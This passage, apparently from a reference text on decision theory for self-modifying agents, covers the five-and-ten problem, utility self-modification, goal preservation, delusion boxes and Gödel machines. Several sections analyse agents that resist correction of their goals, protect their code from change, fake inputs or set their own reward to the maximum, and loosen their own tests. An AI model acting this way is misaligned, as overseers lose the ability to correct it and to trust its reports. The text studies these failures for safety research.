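4. So if S is provable, S is true. This follows from how the agent's program works, so the agent's theory can prove it.
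5. By Löb's theorem, the theory therefore proves S.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Its conclusion is true, but only because the agent acts on it. The agent's theory also proves "if I take the 10, I get 10", which would have been a much better guide.

A real agent can search only through proofs up to some length, so the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies such a version to a program that cooperates if it finds a proof of length at most k that its opponent will cooperate. When two copies meet, each can find the proof only if the other does. This circularity costs the first agent five dollars, but it benefits these two programs, because for any large enough k both find the proof and cooperate.

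Searching for the shortest proofs first would help in this simple case, because "if I take the 10, I get 10" follows directly from the rules. In a more complicated world, the intended proof would have to work through all the details, so a spurious proof that skips most of them could be shorter. According to Demski and Garrabrant, an agent that is only 95% certain it is in a five-and-ten problem can still make the same mistake when reasoning about that case.

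People may have equally strange beliefs about acts they won't perform. In an online discussion of embedded agency, Demski imagines someone who knows that they will take the 10 and thinks they would have to be blind to take the 5. This belief does no harm because the person takes the better bill anyway. But the agent in the five-and-ten problem has its absurd belief about the better act, so it takes the 5.

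### The same fault in conditional probabilities

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs can make a matching mistake. If it is certain to take the 5, the probability of getting 10 dollars given that it takes the 10 is 0/0. One could instead require only that

P(outcome | act) × P(act) = P(outcome and act).

When P(act) is 0, both sides of the equation are 0 whatever the first factor is. The agent can therefore expect to get 0 from taking the 10 without violating the equation, just as, in logic, "if I take the 10, then X" is true for any X when the agent doesn't take the 10.

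A small positive probability makes the ratio well defined, but the ratio can still mislead. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that will take its best act only if cosmic rays damage it. Suppose the best act is to take 10 dollars rather than 5, and the agent would then pay 8 dollars to have itself reset. Its expected gain, given that it takes the 10, is 10 − 8 = 2 dollars, so it takes the 5. The agent is right that, in its present state, it would take the 10 only if damaged. But the damage would be a cause of that act, and the agent wrongly counts the repair cost against choosing the 10 deliberately.

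### Three remedies

One remedy is for the agent to take any bill that it proves it won't take. Suppose its theory proved "if I take the 10, I get 0". The theory also proves "if I take the 10, I get 10" from the rules, and together these imply that the agent doesn't take the 10. The agent would find this proof and take the 10, and the theory could prove that it does by following the agent's program. A consistent theory can't prove both that the agent takes the 10 and that it doesn't, so the agent never finds the spurious proof that taking the 10 yields 0. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) also concludes that an agent must be willing to defy such proofs, since an adversary could otherwise use one to make it take any action.

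An agent that ignores every proof about its own choice can still take a $5 bill over a $10 bill. In Garrabrant's example from the online discussion, two identical agents each choose one of the bills, and both get nothing unless they choose the same one. Each agent can still prove, through Löb's theorem, that its twin takes the $5 bill. If it also knows that their choices will match, it has conflicting proofs about what the $10 bill is worth. If it takes the $5 bill whenever its proofs conflict, both agents take the $5 bill.

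The rule of defying proofs about one's own act can also fail if the agent doesn't draw every available conclusion. Garrabrant notes that the agent might not prove "I take the 5" but still prove "I take the 5 and 1 + 1 = 2". The rule wouldn't count the second proof as one about the agent's act, but the agent could use it to complete the same loop.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a search that doesn't need a separate rule. The agent goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst and takes the first act it can prove leads to one of them. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts by looking for a proof that some act leads to 10 dollars. A spurious proof could lead the agent to take the 5 only if the theory could prove that the agent doesn't take it. But the agent would then take it, and the theory would be inconsistent.

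This works because the agent is evaluating itself. Suppose instead that it evaluates another program that always outputs "low", where "high" would earn 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. The agent can prove that the program never outputs "medium", and therefore that if the program did output "medium", it would earn 3. So the agent may conclude that "medium" is the program's best choice. The search also assumes that the agent can tell whether a proof exists, which no program can always do.

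Another remedy is for the agent to occasionally choose at random, so that every act has a positive probability and experience can correct absurd expectations. An agent that takes the $5 in 1% of cases and the $10 in the rest earns $9.95 on average, only slightly less than if it always took the $10. The agent must actually randomize, because being uncertain about its act gives it no experience of the alternatives. However, some acts are irreversible, and an agent that tries every available act will eventually take one of these, such as shutting itself off.

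Random acts can also give misleading evidence. In another of Garrabrant's examples, an agent chooses heads or tails and wins if a predictor chooses the same. The predictor knows the agent's probabilities but not its choice, and picks whichever side the agent is less likely to choose, or tails if both are equally likely. If the agent chooses heads 99% of the time, the predictor picks tails, so the agent wins only in the 1% of rounds when it chooses tails. It might conclude that tails is better and choose it 99% of the time. The predictor then picks heads, and the agent again wins only 1% of rounds. It would win half the rounds by choosing each side half the time, but it doesn't learn this from its random tries.

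A third remedy is to choose a policy in advance that specifies an act for each observation the agent might make. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a blackmailer who releases a destructive computer virus only if confident that the agent will pay to stop it. An agent that decides only after the virus is released will pay, because paying costs less than the damage. If the agent has a policy of refusing, the blackmailer does not release the virus.

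Choosing a policy also helps in a case that Soares and Fallenstein raise against relying on conditional probabilities. A blackmailer can predict the agent perfectly and knows whether a scandal is about to cost the agent 150 million dollars. The agent assigns a probability of 0.4% to a scandal. The blackmailer writes a message that explains the scheme and asks for 100 million dollars, but sends the message only if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse.

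An agent that receives the message and relies on conditional probabilities will pay. Given that it pays, there is no scandal and it loses 100 million. Given that it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses 150 million. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal. Before any message arrives, the two policies have these losses, in millions:

| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
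| Pay if the message comes | 100 | 150 | 100.2 |
| Refuse if the message comes | 0 | 150 | 0.6 |

The agent should therefore choose the policy of refusing and keep to it after receiving the message, even though the message then means there is a scandal. This is a large improvement, but it doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem. In that problem, the agent observes nothing before choosing, so its only policies are "take the 5" and "take the 10", and it still has to work out what would happen under the one it won't choose.

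Combining policies with proofs can also put an agent at a disadvantage. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein discuss, two players each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each player receives that many dollars if the two numbers add up to 10 or less. A human who knows that the agent can predict people writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, so it receives less than the human despite being the better predictor.

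### Control as tracking what is desirable

All three remedies assume a list of acts from which the agent can choose. Herrmann's account of control derives this list from the agent's own beliefs. It uses Richard Jeffrey's notion of desirability, which is the value an agent expects if a proposition is true. Roughly, an agent controls a set of alternatives if learning that one of them is more desirable makes it more probable.

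Herrmann's example comes from Keats's poem *Hyperion*. The titan Hyperion is deciding whether to fight Apollo, whose sister Artemis might join in. Suppose that fighting is worth 10 to him if Apollo is alone and −10 if Artemis joins, and that not fighting is worth 0. He thinks there is a 0.4 chance that Artemis will join. He can ask the prophetess Phoebe about this, and he thinks there is a 0.5 chance that she will answer in either case. Without an answer, he will fight, because fighting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

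| What Hyperion learns | Probability of learning it | Probability that he fights |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis will join | 0.2 | 0 |
| Artemis will not join | 0.3 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1 |

While Hyperion waits for an answer, his credence that he will fight is 0.8. According to Herrmann, Hyperion has complete control over whether he fights only if two conditions hold. First, for each alternative, there must be something he might learn that would make it the most desirable, where learning nothing also counts. Second, whenever he learns such a thing, the probability of that alternative must become 1. The weather doesn't meet the second condition, because learning that snow would ruin Apollo's chariot might make Hyperion want snow but would not make snow more likely.

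The second condition concerns what Hyperion learns, not just what is true. Even if Artemis will join, Hyperion fights only half the time, because Phoebe may not answer. Herrmann uses this difference to define partial control, which applies to the marathon runner. Suppose the weather will be cool, which makes finishing more desirable than stopping. The runner has some control if learning this makes her more likely to finish than the cool weather alone would, even if she might still give up.

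On this account, credences about acts help to identify the agent's options. Herrmann thinks that Spohn and Levi leave part of the agent's reasoning out of its model, and that Joyce and Hájek add a power to do what the agent is certain it won't do. But he agrees with Levi about the final moment. Once Hyperion has learned everything he expects to learn, the probability of his act is 1, and he can no longer do otherwise.

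Under the definition, a shopper who would find two identical tins of soup equally desirable whatever they learned doesn't control which one they take. Herrmann accepts this odd result and attributes the selection to the world, since deliberation doesn't affect it. It is an open question whether the tracking conditions are enough for control, because an agent's beliefs might satisfy them by accident.

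Control in this sense also doesn't guarantee sensible choices. If an agent is already certain that it will take the $5, taking the $10 has probability 0 and is no longer one of its options. The division by zero doesn't arise, but the agent still gets only $5. Before it becomes certain, its probabilities may track desirability perfectly even though its estimate of the value of taking the $10 is wrong.

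## Choosing which utility function judges a change to oneself

Some acts change what an agent will want afterward. A drug might turn a person's love of work into a love of idleness, and a program might edit the part of its code that ranks outcomes. The expected utility formula could then use either the agent's present utility function or its later one.

Suppose an agent can change its utility function tonight and will spend tomorrow either making goods or idling. Its present function assigns 10 to making goods and 0 to idling. The new function assigns 0 to making goods and 100 to idling, so the agent will idle if it makes the change.

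In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) compare three ways an agent can evaluate a change to itself. A hedonistic agent evaluates the future with the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function, but predicts that it will follow its current plan even if it modifies itself. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but predicts that it will act on a new one if it adopts it.

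| Agent | Value of keeping its function | Value of changing it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 | 100 | changes |
| Ignorant | 10 | 10 | either |
| Realistic | 10 | 0 | keeps |

If the ignorant agent breaks the tie with a coin toss, it will make goods only half the time. That is worth 5 on average under its present utility function, although the agent expected 10.

### The three value functions

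In the formal model, each action consists of something the agent does in the world and its choice of utility function for the next step. The agent's policy can depend on the whole history of its actions and observations. Each step of delay multiplies the weight of utility by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

Let h be the history after the action and the observation that follows it. The present utility function is u_t, and the one the action installs is u_{t+1}. The policy the agent is evaluating is π, and the policy it will actually follow after the action is π_{t+1}. The value Q of an action is then:

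- Hedonistic: Q = E[u_{t+1}(h) + γ V^π(h)]
- Ignorant: Q = E[u_t(h) + γ V^π(h)]
- Realistic: Q = E[u_t(h) + γ V^{π_{t+1}}(h)]

E is the expected value according to the agent's own beliefs. V is the value of continuing from h under the policy in the superscript, calculated by the same rule. The ignorant and realistic agents also use u_t for every later step, while the hedonistic agent scores each step with the utility function it will have just after that step.

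Utility in the model is between 0 and 1 at each step, so the total can't exceed 1 + γ + γ² + ..., which is 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. Everitt and his co-authors prove a theorem about each agent:

- A hedonistic agent can do no better than adopt a function that gives 1 to every history. By its own reckoning it then gets the full 1/(1 − γ), whatever it does in the world.
- An ignorant agent gives the same value to two actions that differ only in how they modify it, so its best policy may include a ruinous modification.
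- If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by its original function.

The last proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent adopts a policy under which it would act worse, by its original utility function, after some observation it might make. A realistic agent foresees this and counts the loss. Taking the same action in the world but keeping its old policy would have had a higher value, so adopting the new policy wasn't optimal.

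One example is a chess-playing agent that is rewarded for winning and discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 forever. A hedonistic agent uses the bug, but a realistic agent leaves its utility function alone because it foresees that it would play bad chess after the change.

Everitt and colleagues concede that realistic agents do well by their original utility function almost by definition, since they maximize it. They also prove that *every* optimal policy is safe in this sense, even one that breaks ties at random. In 2012, Bill Hibbard had shown only that some optimal policy makes no modifications, which is also true of ignorant agents. A realistic agent may still rewrite itself in harmless ways, such as to compute the same answers faster.

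Everitt and his co-authors measure performance by the original utility function, which is the natural standard for someone who built the agent to make goods or play chess. But the hedonistic agent will get very high utility according to the function it adopts, so none of this proves that it has made a mistake.

A better objection is that the hedonistic agent compares numbers from two different scales. The unit of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is arbitrary, so dividing the new function by 20 changes none of the preferences it represents. Idling would then be worth 5 instead of 100, and the agent would keep its present function. The formal model fixes the scale by limiting utilities to the range from 0 to 1, but that range is only a convention.

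### What goal preservation requires

The realistic agent illustrates Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that an intelligent agent will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its later self still pursues them. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives a strong form of this argument, in which an agent that cares only about maximizing its utility function will never take an action it expects to alter that function.

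"Never" is too strong. Suppose a benefactor will make 20 goods tomorrow if the agent changes its function tonight. By the present function, changing is now worth 20 and keeping is worth 10, so a realistic agent changes. The theorem about realistic agents rules out such offers through one of its assumptions:

- The agent foresees how each modification would affect its later actions.
- It judges the whole future by its present function.
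- Its initial policy is exactly optimal, given its beliefs.
- Neither its utility function nor the world responds to the modification itself.
- Nobody else modifies the agent.

The first assumption is hard to meet, because an agent may need proofs about how its changed self will reason in order to foresee what that self will do. The second is a choice of value function, and philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires that choice.

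*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) distinguishes choosing suitable means to one's ends from choosing the ends themselves, and argues that an agent can abandon a goal without any failure in its choice of means. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic simplifies one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, as her goal requires, and stops on the second, when she no longer has the goal. There seems to be no day on which she fails to pursue a goal she has.

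The critic answers that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knowingly gives up something she needs to get one. Southan, Ward and Semler reject this kind of objection in their paper. They hold that an agent may rationally set itself up to fail at a present goal if it will no longer have that goal when the failure comes. Answering another commenter, one of the co-authors adds that an agent may consider its present goal and still treat failing at it as irrelevant in a future where it no longer has that goal. The co-author accepts that keeping a goal is usually a good way to achieve it, but denies that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals.

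The critic is right about Marian if she wants the wall to be blue, because losing that desire wouldn't make it blue. But some desires matter to people only while they last. Someone who craves a cigarette would be just as happy to lose the craving as to smoke, while few parents would accept a pill that made them stop caring whether their children were safe. So whether an agent preserves a goal depends on the kind of goal, as well as on how well the agent reasons. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, finds that even for an agent with randomly selected desires, rationality favors choices that preserve them, though favoring such choices is weaker than requiring them.

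Goal preservation can also be unwelcome. If the designers of a realistic agent gave it the wrong utility function, the agent will resist correction. If its function is supposed to change as it learns what they want, it has a reason to stop the learning. It may also remove any habit of occasionally acting at random, since random acts usually lower expected utility. This would undo one of the remedies for the five-and-ten problem.

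*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to turn an ordinary goal into one under which the agent accepts updates. Roughly, an agent that accepts an update gets the score it would have expected if it had prevented the update without losing any score by doing so. In the example, the agent would score 10 whether it accepted or refused the new function. The result covers goals that don't include preserving themselves, and it assumes that an update affects nothing except the goal. The method deliberately makes the agent indifferent in much the way the ignorant agent is, so the agent has no reason to care whether an update is good, and somebody else has to judge that.

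### Agents that can alter their inputs

An agent can stop doing its task without changing its utility function. Suppose the agent that makes goods measures its output with a counter, and its utility function depends only on the reading. If it can make the counter show 10 goods while it idles, its present function assigns this a value of 10. The realistic agent would accept this, because its utility function stays the same.

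In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this problem with agents modeled on AIXI. They gave each agent a "delusion box", a device that sits between the world and the agent's senses and changes observations in any way the agent programs. They compared four agents:

| What the agent maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|
| Reward that arrives with its observations | Sets the reward to its maximum |
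| Observations that meet a goal, the sooner the better | Produces the shortest series of observations that meets the goal |
| Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a series that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge of its environment | Avoids relying on it |

The agents don't know at first that the box exists. Let P be the reward-seeking agent's credence that it does, and let r be the average reward the agent expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step, because the reward is 1 if the box works. Not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), since the reward might be as high as 1 if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once P is above 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the threshold is 2/3.

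The goal-seeking agent may need much less evidence. Its utility halves with each step of delay, so if the box can meet the goal in three steps and meeting it without the box takes ten, a credence of 1/128 is enough.

The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself. It is the only one of the four agents that behaves as intended, but it is of little use to someone who wants an agent to make goods. One can also define utility over the agent's actions or the state of the world, instead of only its observations. The agent must then infer how much utility it is getting, and can no longer increase it just by changing what it sees.

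Ring and Orseau next allowed the environment to read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the program can only be the original reward-seeking agent, which sets its reward to 1, or a "simpleton" that always sets it to 0. The reward is then 1 exactly when the original code is intact, so it no longer has anything to do with the agent's task. The best policy for the reward-seeking agent is therefore the same as for an agent whose only aim is to keep its code from changing.

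An agent that cares only about its own survival may stop learning. Suppose that whenever the agent takes a certain action, the environment deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. Once the agent thinks deletion is likely enough, it will never take the action again, so it won't find out if the action later becomes harmless.

### Agents that choose slightly worse than the best

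The theorem about realistic agents requires the initial policy to be exactly optimal. Whether a nearly optimal agent is nearly safe depends on the kind of imperfection it has, as Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) show in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*.

An agent is an ε-optimizer if the expected discounted utility of its actions is at most ε below the best available. If a self-modifying agent with discount factor γ starts as an ε-optimizer, its expected loss from step t onward can be as large as the smaller of ε/γ^(t − 1) and 1/(1 − γ), to within a factor of γ.

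Let ε be 0.01 and γ be 0.9, so the highest possible total is 10. Suppose an agent takes the right action for 66 steps and then, through a series of self-modifications, becomes one that takes the wrong action forever. Viewed from step 67, it loses all 10 units. Viewed from the first step, this loss has a weight of 0.9^66, or about 0.00096, so it comes to 0.0096. That is within the tolerance of 0.01, so the agent may accept the plan.

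Errors in an agent's knowledge have a different effect. The table gives upper bounds on the loss from each step onward, again with γ = 0.9.

| Imperfection | Step 1 | Step 51 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices up to 0.01 below the best | 0.01 | 1.94 | 10 |
| Utility function wrong by up to 0.01 per step | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Probabilities wrong by up to 0.01 per step | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

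An agent with slightly wrong beliefs or utilities still optimizes perfectly by its own standards. It never adopts a policy that looks worse to it, so its error doesn't grow. The same is true of an agent that discounts the future too heavily. But an agent that chooses imperfectly can pass on a worse policy to its later self, which can then make the policy worse still.

One can reply that the total loss never exceeds 0.01 by the agent's own discounted utility function. If the agent really cares that little about step 67, nothing has gone wrong. Tětek and colleagues accept this, but point out that designers often add a discount factor only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. Such designers would care about step 67 as much as step 1. The decline is also faster when discounting is heavier, and with a γ of 0.99 the bound wouldn't reach its maximum until about step 918.

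These are worst cases, and the paper doesn't claim that a typical agent will decline this way. It assumes that the agent can rewrite itself completely at every step and that nobody corrects it. It also sets a fixed limit on the size of the agent's errors, where a more realistic model might make large errors rare. The result does show that a guarantee that an agent chooses almost perfectly today doesn't cover its later selves.

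### Improvements that damage later learning

A change can also leave an agent's goals intact but make it worse at learning how to achieve them. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study agents that modify themselves whenever they can prove that the change immediately increases their utility. The proof concerns only the limited evidence the agent has at the time. They call the conflict between this test and the conditions for reliable learning the "utility-learning tension".

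The main example is an agent that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes, according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative at each number. A polynomial of degree 1 can switch class only once along the line, while one of degree 9 can switch up to nine times. The agent may raise the degree by one whenever this increases its utility.

Suppose the agent has seen ten numbers whose classes came from tosses of a fair coin. With a polynomial of degree 9, it can fit all ten perfectly, whatever the tosses were. If its utility depends on this fit, each increase in degree that removes an error looks like an improvement to the agent. But it will still classify new numbers correctly only half the time.

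The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension of a family of rules is the size of the largest set of points that the family can classify in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d, it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues combine all the rules the agent could ever reach by modifying itself into one family. They prove that the agent can learn reliably from a finite sample, whatever the source of its data, exactly when this family's VC dimension is finite. A finite VC dimension at each stage isn't enough, because an agent using polynomials might keep raising the degree forever.

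The proof that such an agent will actually destroy its ability to learn needs a stronger assumption, that its utility function rewards greater capacity for its own sake. An agent that valued only accurate long-run predictions, and could foresee the effects of raising the degree, would count the damage against raising it. The agents in this model consider only the immediate increase. However, an agent that doesn't know where its data come from may have no good way to estimate that damage, and then a limit on capacity is a sensible precaution.

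Wang and colleagues propose that an agent accept a change only if the change reduces errors on a separate set of data by a margin large enough to rule out luck, and the new rules belong to a family whose size the agent fixed in advance. With high probability, each accepted change then lowers the true error rate by at least some amount τ. If the error rate starts at 0.30, the best rule in the family has an error rate of 0.10, and τ is 0.02, the agent can accept at most ten changes.

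The tests work only if the agent can't weaken them. An agent that is allowed to edit its own tests could find that a looser one increases its immediate utility. A further test could check such edits, but it would need protection too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this regress and don't claim to have solved it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the same idea to correction by people. An agent whose capacity grows without limit may fit a finite number of corrections perfectly and learn nothing general from them. It could then accept every correction and still not behave as the people correcting it wanted.

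### People who expect their values to change

People can't rewrite their utility functions at will, but they make choices that they expect to change what they value, such as emigrating, joining a religious order or having a child. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that standard decision theory can't guide some of these choices. She calls an experience "transformative" if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without having it, as a first taste of durian does, and also changes their core preferences.

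In Paul's best-known example, a person has one chance to become a vampire. Friends who have become vampires all love it, but say that no human can understand what it is like. The person can't imagine the experience well enough to assign it a utility, so the expected utility formula is missing a value. Paul thinks the same is true of having a first child, if the parents base the choice on what it will be like for them.

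This problem affects only some agents that face a change in their values. The realistic agent knows that it would idle after the change and that idling is worth 0 to it, so it doesn't need to know how pleasant idling would be. But a person whose present utility function gives weight to how their life will feel needs to know how it would feel after the change. Paul's argument therefore applies to many human choices even if the present function is the right one for judging the change.

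Richard Pettigrew replied in 2015 that one can treat an unknown utility like any other unknown fact. If someone has a credence of 0.2 that the new life would be worth 100 to them and 0.8 that it would be worth 5, its expected utility is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 5 = 24. They can base these credences on the reports of people who have made the same choice.

Paul objects that a person who relies on such reports sets aside their own point of view in one of the most personal decisions of their life. She suggests they instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like. Pettigrew's reply fills the gap in the formula, and people sensibly rely on others' experience in many important decisions. But it leaves open whose utilities should count. If every vampire is glad to be one, that is good evidence of what the person would value afterward, but much weaker evidence that they should become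 one.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that a person should value each way their life might go by taking a weighted average of the utilities that their past, present and future selves in that life would assign to it. They should then use their present credences to choose the act with the highest expected value of this average.

Suppose a potter is choosing between making goods and idling, with the same utilities as before. As an apprentice, she valued making goods at 30 and idling at 0.

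| Weights for past, present and future | Keep her values and make goods | Change her values and idle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 6 + 5 + 3 = 14 | 0 + 0 + 30 = 30 |
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 6 + 7 + 1 = 14 | 0 + 0 + 10 = 10 |

The potter should change under the first set of weights but not under the second. Pettigrew doesn't claim that every rational person must use the same weights. If all the weight goes to the present self, the potter chooses like the realistic agent, and if it all goes to the future self, she chooses like the hedonistic one.

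This compromise is attractive for people, who often feel bound by old commitments and responsible to the person they will become. But even a small weight on the future gives the potter some of the hedonistic agent's incentive. If a different treatment would make idling worth 2,000 to her, a weight of 0.01 on her future self would justify the treatment.

The average also requires a common scale for all her selves. Dividing the new utilities by 20 reduces idling's contribution from 30 to 1.5 under the first set of weights, and she should then keep her values. To set a common scale, Pettigrew suggests looking for a pair of outcomes whose difference in value stayed the same through the change. The potter might find that avoiding a toothache matters as much to her after the treatment as before, and use that as the unit. If the treatment changed how much everything mattered to her, there would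 be no such pair.

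## Deciding whether to trust the reasoning of a modified self

An agent that uses its present utility function to judge a change to itself still has to predict what its changed self will do. It usually can't predict each choice, because if it could work out everything a cleverer successor would choose, it wouldn't need the successor. It therefore needs a general reason to expect the successor's choices to be good, without knowing in advance what they will be.

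A proof would be an agent's strongest reason to trust the reasoning of a modified self. Yudkowsky explains why in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the forum post that introduced his 2013 paper with Marcello Herreshoff. Suppose every rewrite passes its tests but has an independent 1% chance of containing a hidden fault that ruins the agent. After 100 rewrites, the chance that the agent is still sound is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Risk doesn't accumulate this way with proofs, because if the axioms are true, so is every theorem the agent relies on. An axiom about the hardware might be false, but that risk doesn't grow with each rewrite.

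### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine (2003) is a program that rewrites itself only when it has a proof that the rewrite would increase its expected utility. It starts with a problem solver, which may be poor, and a proof searcher. The searcher has axioms describing the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, the resources that computation uses, and the utility function.

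1. The problem solver deals with the world while the searcher generates possible rewrites and proofs about them.
2. For each rewrite, the searcher looks for a proof of a "target theorem", which states that running the rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and searching further.
3. If the searcher finds a proof in time, the machine runs the rewrite. This can replace any of its software, including the searcher.

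The searcher divides its time among proof-generating programs, giving shorter programs larger shares. For example, a program that gets 1/1,024 of the time and needs a million steps will finish before the searcher has used about 2.1 billion steps. The utility function can include a penalty for this time, so that the machine's decisions account for how long it spends reasoning.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber) proves that any rewrite the machine makes to its own code is the best one available to it, assuming its axioms are consistent. Before making a rewrite, the machine must prove that doing so has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone, where leaving it alone includes adopting any rewrite that its proof searcher would find later. If waiting for a better rewrite had higher expected utility, this theorem would be false, and a machine with sound axioms couldn't have proved it. Schmidhuber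 acknowledges that the machine has to ignore any improvement whose usefulness it can't prove, and this limitation turns out to be severe.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that an agent of this kind has trouble approving even a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, derive the problem for a simple agent that has a safe default act, such as doing nothing, and a clever but untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent takes a suggestion only if it comes with a proof, in some theory T, that the suggested act is at least as good as the default. Anyone who believes T's theorems can conclude that this agent never does worse than its default.

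Now suppose the suggestion is to become a successor with the same design and a better suggester. To approve it, the agent would reason as follows:

1. The successor's default act is at least as good as the agent's own. (Assume that the agent can prove this.)
2. The successor will take either its default act or an act that it has proved, in T, to be at least as good.
3. If T proves that an act is at least as good as the default, then it is.
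4. So becoming the successor is at least as good as the agent's default.

The difficulty is step 3. The agent can't check the successor's proof in advance because it doesn't know which act the successor will choose. It therefore needs □S → S for every sentence S of the form "this act is at least as good as the default". By Löb's theorem, T proves □S → S only if it also proves S, so T would have to prove that every possible act, however destructive, is at least as good as doing nothing. Otherwise, the agent can't complete the argument and must reject a successor that anyone who trusts T would approve.

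Fallenstein and Soares show that Gödel machines face the same obstacle and another one. A Gödel machine stays as it is by default, so to prove that a rewrite is better, it has to prove an upper limit on how well it would do unchanged. If T were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and the unchanged machine might adopt any program, even the best one by luck. The machine can't rule this out, because T can't prove its own consistency.

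Schmidhuber's theorem is still true, but it covers only the rewrites that the machine makes, and it may make none. He suggests, for example, that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher might be easy to prove useful. But if T were inconsistent, a faster search might only reach a disastrous rewrite sooner, so the same doubt seems to apply.

### A chain of weaker theories

The simplest way to avoid this problem is for each successor to use a weaker theory than the agent that approves it. Let T0 be standard set theory. T1 is T0 plus, for each sentence S, an axiom stating that if T0 proves S, then S is true. T2 adds the corresponding axioms about T1, and T3 adds those about T2. An agent that uses T3 can then complete step 3 for a successor that uses T2.

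| Rewrite | Agent's theory | Successor's theory | Can the agent approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | T3 | T2 | yes |
| Second | T2 | T1 | yes |
| Third | T1 | T0 | yes |
| Fourth | T0 | T0 | no |

After three rewrites, the agent can continue only by giving its successor a theory weaker than set theory. Starting with T7 allows seven rewrites. An agent could start with a theory that contains T0, T1, T2 and all the rest, but its first successor would have to use one particular theory from the list, which would again limit the number of further rewrites.

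Each successor also proves fewer theorems than the agent before it. For example, T1 proves that set theory is consistent, but T0 doesn't. This is a poor form of self-improvement, even if every rewrite improves the agent's hardware and search methods.

### The procrastination paradox

If the agent accepts step 3 for its own theory by adding it as an axiom, the theory becomes inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares use an informal example to show that this problem is more than a technicality of formal logic.

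An agent wants a certain button pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same code. It reasons like this:

1. If it waits now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that waiting again still leads to a press.
2. Whatever it proves is true.
3. Either way, the button gets pressed, so waiting is as good as pressing.

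The agent waits. At the next step it goes through the same argument and waits again, so it never presses the button.

The paradox arises only if there is no last step. With a deadline at step ten, an agent that had waited until then would see that waiting again meant failure, and would press the button. The argument also assumes that pressing later is as good as pressing now, so a small penalty for each step of delay would undermine it. But many real goals have no natural deadline, and an agent shouldn't need one to act.

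An agent that uses standard set theory does press the button, because it can't prove that waiting is good enough and pressing is its default act. The Löbian obstacle protects it from the paradox, so any way around the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back. Using probabilities isn't enough to ensure this, since the credences that Christiano and his co-authors constructed, which let an agent know its own credences almost exactly, lead to a version of the same paradox.

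### Escapes that don't run out

Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories in which each one proves that the next is trustworthy about a limited class of statements. These are claims that every number passes some mechanical check, such as "at every time step, the AI has not destroyed the world". Because the sequence is infinite, an agent can approve rewrites indefinitely. Every theory in the sequence proves only true statements, so an agent using them can't put off pressing the button forever while proving that it will be pressed.

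Claims about expected utility aren't obviously of this form, because they concern an infinite future. Fallenstein and Soares get around this by discounting later utilities. With utilities of at most 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first 50 steps adds at most about 0.05. The claim that the rewrite is at least as good as the default then becomes a series of checks on longer and longer finite stretches, each allowing for the most that the remaining steps could add. This requires computable utilities and discount factors.

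The drawback is that the agent has to move to the next theory in the sequence every time. *Vingean Reflection*, a forum post on the results of a MIRI workshop, compares several proposals of this kind. "Waterfalls" are endless chains of theories, and "model polymorphism" lets an agent trust exact copies of itself, but only for some of its goals.

| Proposal | Gets past the Löbian obstacle | Avoids procrastination | Trusts an exact copy of itself |
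|---|---|---|---|
| Marcello's waterfall | yes | no | no |
| Consistency waterfall | yes | yes | no |
| Model polymorphism | yes | yes | about future decisions only |

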